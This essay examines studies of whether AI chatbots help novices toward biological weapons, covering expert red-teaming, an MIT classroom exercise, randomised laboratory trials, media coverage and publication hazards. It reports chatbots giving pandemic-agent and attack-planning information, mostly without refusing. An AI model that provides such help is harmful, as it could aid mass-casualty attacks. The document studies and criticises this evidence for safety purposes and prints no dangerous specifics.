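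Other methods may be better at finding dangers nobody has thought of. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), The Star's republication of an April 2026 New York Times article, describes specialists who test chatbots for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A novice working on an assigned proxy task is unlikely to prompt such an answer, and might not recognise its importance.

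Companies can also look for dangers in how their customers use a model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Five cases selected by a company can't show how common such use is. But the laboratory trials so far have recruited only novices, and these cases are a reason to include trained scientists in future trials.

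There is therefore good evidence that observing people use models shows how the models help or fail them, but much less evidence that it uncovers entirely new dangers.

### Why a surprise needs a second study

Researchers who search their data for interesting patterns will find some that are due to chance. Suppose they examine 100 possible patterns, of which ten are real. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting a real pattern and a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can expect to find five real patterns and 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of their discoveries would be wrong.

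Suppose they test those discoveries on new participants, in a study with an 80% chance of detecting each real pattern. On average, four of the real patterns and about 0.2 of the false ones would pass, so about 95% of the remaining discoveries would be right. Reanalysing the original data can't weed out the false patterns in this way, because the coincidences that produced them are still in the data. An exploratory finding, one that researchers did not plan to test, therefore needs a new confirmatory study with a prediction written down in advance.

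Real effects also tend to look too large when researchers first notice them. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the study's standard error is also 5 points. An estimated gain would be statistically significant only if it were at least 9.8 points, nearly twice the true gain. Researchers who planned the next study around a gain of 10 points would recruit only about a quarter of the people they needed.

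The finding that heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells is exploratory in this sense. Hong and colleagues specified most of their comparisons between kinds of participant before they knew who was in which group, but they specified this one afterwards. Participants also chose how much to use the models. A confirmatory trial could randomly assign some participants to receive much more practice and encouragement, then check whether they succeeded more often.

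Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to models "did improve cell culture performance". Their main evidence is that people with models succeeded sooner and in fewer attempts, because the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. A new trial would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the same difference in success rates in a two-sided test, and more if the true difference is smaller. But it would need only this one of the five tasks, so each person could take part for less time.

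Hindustan Times reports that Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. If the new trial uses newer models and finds a larger benefit, readers won't know whether the models improved or the first trial missed something. Giving some participants the 2025 models would help answer that, if the developers still offered them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest another way to use exploratory findings. A group of institutions would run one or more large studies to find exactly where models help people, then use the findings to build a benchmark that developers could run on every new model. The findings would then stay useful long after the original models were out of date. Researchers would still need to check periodically that a good score meant people did better with the model.

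### One hour in a classroom

The second claim, that the results inform non-experts, is easiest to examine through an exercise that was not a proper uplift study. Soice and colleagues ran it in 2023 in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course called "Safeguarding the Future".

Students without a scientific background and some of the instructors formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level training in science did not take part. Each group spent an hour trying to get chatbots to guide it through choosing, designing and obtaining something likely to cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 and several free alternatives, and members could also use search engines on their own devices. The groups did no laboratory work. They reported what they had found, and Soice and colleagues based their paper on those reports.

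The chatbots supplied information about each stage, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that chatbots cannot yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses could cause one, rather than to the models' limits or safeguards.

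They recommended that outside specialists test large models before release, and that companies screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous scientific papers from the models' training data, and estimated that leaving out under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would remove nearly all the risk.

The main criticism of the exercise is that it had no control group using only search engines, so it can't show what the chatbots added. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, published in the same month, called it an open question whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching people about subjects that can be used for harm.

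Adding three groups without chatbots would have helped only a little. Even if all three groups with chatbots had succeeded and all three without them had failed, chance alone would produce that result 5% of the time. The participants also were not typical novices, because the students had already heard experts discuss biological risks and some participants taught the course.

Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the work a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous set of experiments with detailed records. The exercise is good evidence that chatbots in 2023 would discuss these subjects with intelligent non-scientists. It doesn't show that the chatbots made the participants more capable than a search engine would have, or that any of them could have acted on what they learned.

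Some of the coverage did not make this distinction. The Decoder's headline, *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, describes something nobody in the exercise did. The article also attributes the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently because the writer mistook Cambridge, Massachusetts, where MIT is located, for the University of Cambridge.

### The case for publishing it

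Soice and colleagues considered the results worrying enough to publish, so that others could fix the problem. They judged the risk of revealing the problem tolerable because the viruses the chatbots discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if someone deliberately released one.

The first argument is reasonable. Developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and public pressure may persuade them to fix one they would otherwise ignore.

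The second argument is weaker, because a small probability of an enormous harm can still be a serious risk. The paper estimates that releasing one of these viruses would kill a million people on average, even if it had only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic. Both arguments also justify revealing that the weakness exists, which can be done without describing in detail what the chatbots said. A short public summary, with the details sent privately to developers and officials, would have achieved most of the purpose.

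The paper recommends universal screening of DNA orders, and Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, is affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops software for that screening. The recommendation may well be right, but the exercise didn't test whether screening would have stopped anyone.

### From the classroom to policymakers

Esvelt took the same concern to officials. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration for which ChatGPT gave instructions for assembling a dangerous pathogen. According to The Star, a colleague took a box of the unassembled materials to a White House meeting on biological risks. A physical demonstration is easier to grasp than a risk ratio, but this one did not compare ChatGPT with a search engine either. An expert had also chosen the questions and judged whether the answers were correct, so it provided little evidence of what a novice could do.

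Esvelt set out his concerns in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (May 2025), a set of slides that the California State Assembly has put on its website. SecureBio, the non-profit with which he and the paper's first author were affiliated, also sent comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about the 2023 presidential order on AI. SecureBio said it had expanded its technical team to investigate the misuse of AI in biology.

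These examples show that people involved in the exercise reached policymakers, but not that the exercise changed a policy. Its influence on later research is easier to trace. Hong and colleagues cite it when describing the belief among researchers and policymakers that models could help people learn complex laboratory skills, which their trial then tested with a control group.

### Two trials in one month

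In February 2026, journalists had two controlled studies to report. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written questions, which seemed to conflict with Hong and colleagues' laboratory result. A short headline can cover only one of these findings.

The organisations behind the studies also described them very differently. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, then describes a "positive trend". This summary is fair, but readers may forget that the trend could be due to chance.

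Scale AI, which led the other study, opens its account by claiming that a model can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. The study doesn't support such a strong comparison, because no one tested whether the novices learned anything they could use elsewhere.

*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article, criticises coverage that led with the claim that models made people 4.16 times as accurate, when people with models still got most answers wrong. The criticism is fair, but the problem started in the study's own abstract, which presents the odds ratio of 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies.

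Hindustan Times covered both studies in one article and reported how many people completed the laboratory tasks. The headline, "How AI tools could enable bioterrorism", did not mention that the larger laboratory trial had found no significant help from AI. The article also called that trial the first to randomise people in a laboratory, but Romero-Severson and colleagues had already published their randomised pilot with ten people.

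In the same article, two of the laboratory trial's senior authors emphasised different lessons from it. Joe Torres said the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti said people should not dismiss the fact that some novices managed to make a virus at all. Both statements fit the data, but five of the nine people who completed the core tasks had no access to AI, so Righetti's point is about how hard the work is for a beginner and isn't evidence that AI makes it easier.

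*From Protocol to Pipette* also discusses the studies together and calls the combined picture "nuanced and useful". Covering both studies is much more informative than reporting on either alone.

### What the expert testers' transcripts showed

The New York Times report in April relied instead on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had discussed biological attacks. Specialists gave these to the newspaper, which showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the chatbots' strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

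The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could do the work, comparing it to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI. The article also mentioned research suggesting that chatbots help novices with some laboratory skills but not particularly with the full range of work needed to make a virus.

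The transcripts are strong evidence that the models would produce alarming text, and the outside reviews are useful evidence about its quality. But as with other red teaming that lacks a control group, neither can show how much the text would improve anyone's chance of success. The testers were also experts who knew what to ask, so a novice might not have got the same answers.

The article also describes a real case with the same limitation. Indian police arrested a physician they accused of plotting an attack, and an investigator said the man had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information he had sought was already available online. The case suggests that would-be attackers use chatbots, but nobody can observe what this man would have managed without one.

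Other outlets shortened the story. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* said that a model had given a scientist "viable" instructions, but the original article described no test of whether they would work. It also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's response to one conversation as if she were dismissing this kind of expert testing. The San Francisco news site SFist kept the warning that an attack would still require considerable expertise. Neither version mentioned the laboratory research on novices, which was the most direct evidence on whether a beginner could use such advice.

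This table compares some of the public statements with the evidence behind them:

| Source | Statement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Chatbots let people with no laboratory training create pandemic viruses | Chatbots gave non-scientists information, and nobody made anything |
| Scale AI | Years of study can sometimes be approximated in hours | Novices with models scored in the experts' range on some written questions |
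| Hindustan Times | People who relied more on chatbots did no better | The trial tested this for growing cells only, and the data also allow a fairly large benefit |
| Futurism | A model gave viable instructions for an attack | An expert found the instructions alarming, but the original article reports no test of them |
| SFist | An attack would still require significant expertise | Experts' opinions, and the low completion rates in Active Site's trial |

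### How publicity can do harm

A result of "no significant uplift" can reassure people more than it should. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do, because models, software and users are all improving. Headlines rarely include that warning, and they may still be circulating when much better models are available. The opposite mistake is to treat any measurable gain as evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Reporters could avoid much of both mistakes by giving the number of people who succeeded in each group, the date of the models and the task.

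Publicity could also help attackers. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as the details of a dangerous method. Zhang and colleagues discuss a subtler kind, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a possibility might lead someone to try it. They acknowledge that their own study creates one by showing that novices with models can match experts on some questions.

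They still argue that the finding should be published, because concealing it would make it harder for others to develop safeguards, training and access controls. They published combined results and left out instructions that someone could misuse. The case for publishing is stronger here than it was for the classroom exercise, because people can understand and debate a success rate without seeing dangerous content. This is an advantage of controlled trials with safe proxy tasks over transcripts of a model discussing an attack.

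The New York Times withheld the name of one pathogen and some other specifics, but it printed several of the chatbots' general ideas. According to the article, Esvelt and other scientists worried that such reports could guide attackers, but hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. The company that hired Relman added safeguards after his tests, though he considered them insufficient. This is some evidence for that hope, but it better supports the value of expert testing than of publicity, because he had reported the problem to the company privately.

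The law also limits what researchers can demonstrate. Hindustan Times points out that developing the components of a biological weapon to prove uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The public will therefore have to rely on harmless tasks and experts' opinions to judge the risk, even though a more realistic demonstration might be more convincing.

Developers can benefit from almost any result. A large gain suggests that their model is powerful, and they look careful when they announce new safeguards, while a small gain suggests that the model is safe to sell. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices dangerous help. When the New York Times asked the same companies about particular chats a year later, they said that the chats did not provide enough detail to cause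 harm.

These positions are compatible, since a model can be worrying overall even if one conversation is harmless. But each position suited the companies when they took it. Readers can allow for this self-interest by asking whether a company would also have published the opposite result, and whether outsiders chose the test. Other parties have interests too. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed, and Esvelt has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

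### Do the studies change what people believe?

The evidence on non-experts' beliefs is mostly indirect. The closest thing to a direct test is Active Site's trial, where participants who used the models lost confidence in them and those who worked without them gained confidence. But these participants spent eight weeks in the trial, and people who only read about one may react differently.

The survey by Parry and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after they learned the trial's results, but it covered only specialists and experienced forecasters. Ordinary readers may respond differently.

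Research on public opinion gives reason to doubt that uplift figures reach many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least. The paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

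Trippenbach and colleagues also compared internet searches before and after prominent events. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after a widely reported statement by AI experts in 2023 and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

None of this research concerned uplift studies. Searches measure curiosity rather than belief, and people can become more worried without searching for anything. The paper was also written to advise campaigners on how to mobilise the public, which is different from helping people estimate a risk accurately. Still, its explanation for the pattern, that people respond more to concrete stories they can relate to, suggests that an account like Relman's may influence readers more than a success rate from a trial, in which case the least controlled evidence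 could influence public debate the most.

An experiment could test this cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a summary of the laboratory trial, an account of an expert's alarming conversation, both, or an unrelated article. They could then ask readers how likely they think an AI-assisted attack is, and whether people with chatbots completed the laboratory tasks more often than people without them. The second question has a known answer, so the responses would show whether readers had understood the evidence or had only become more or less afraid. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasted.
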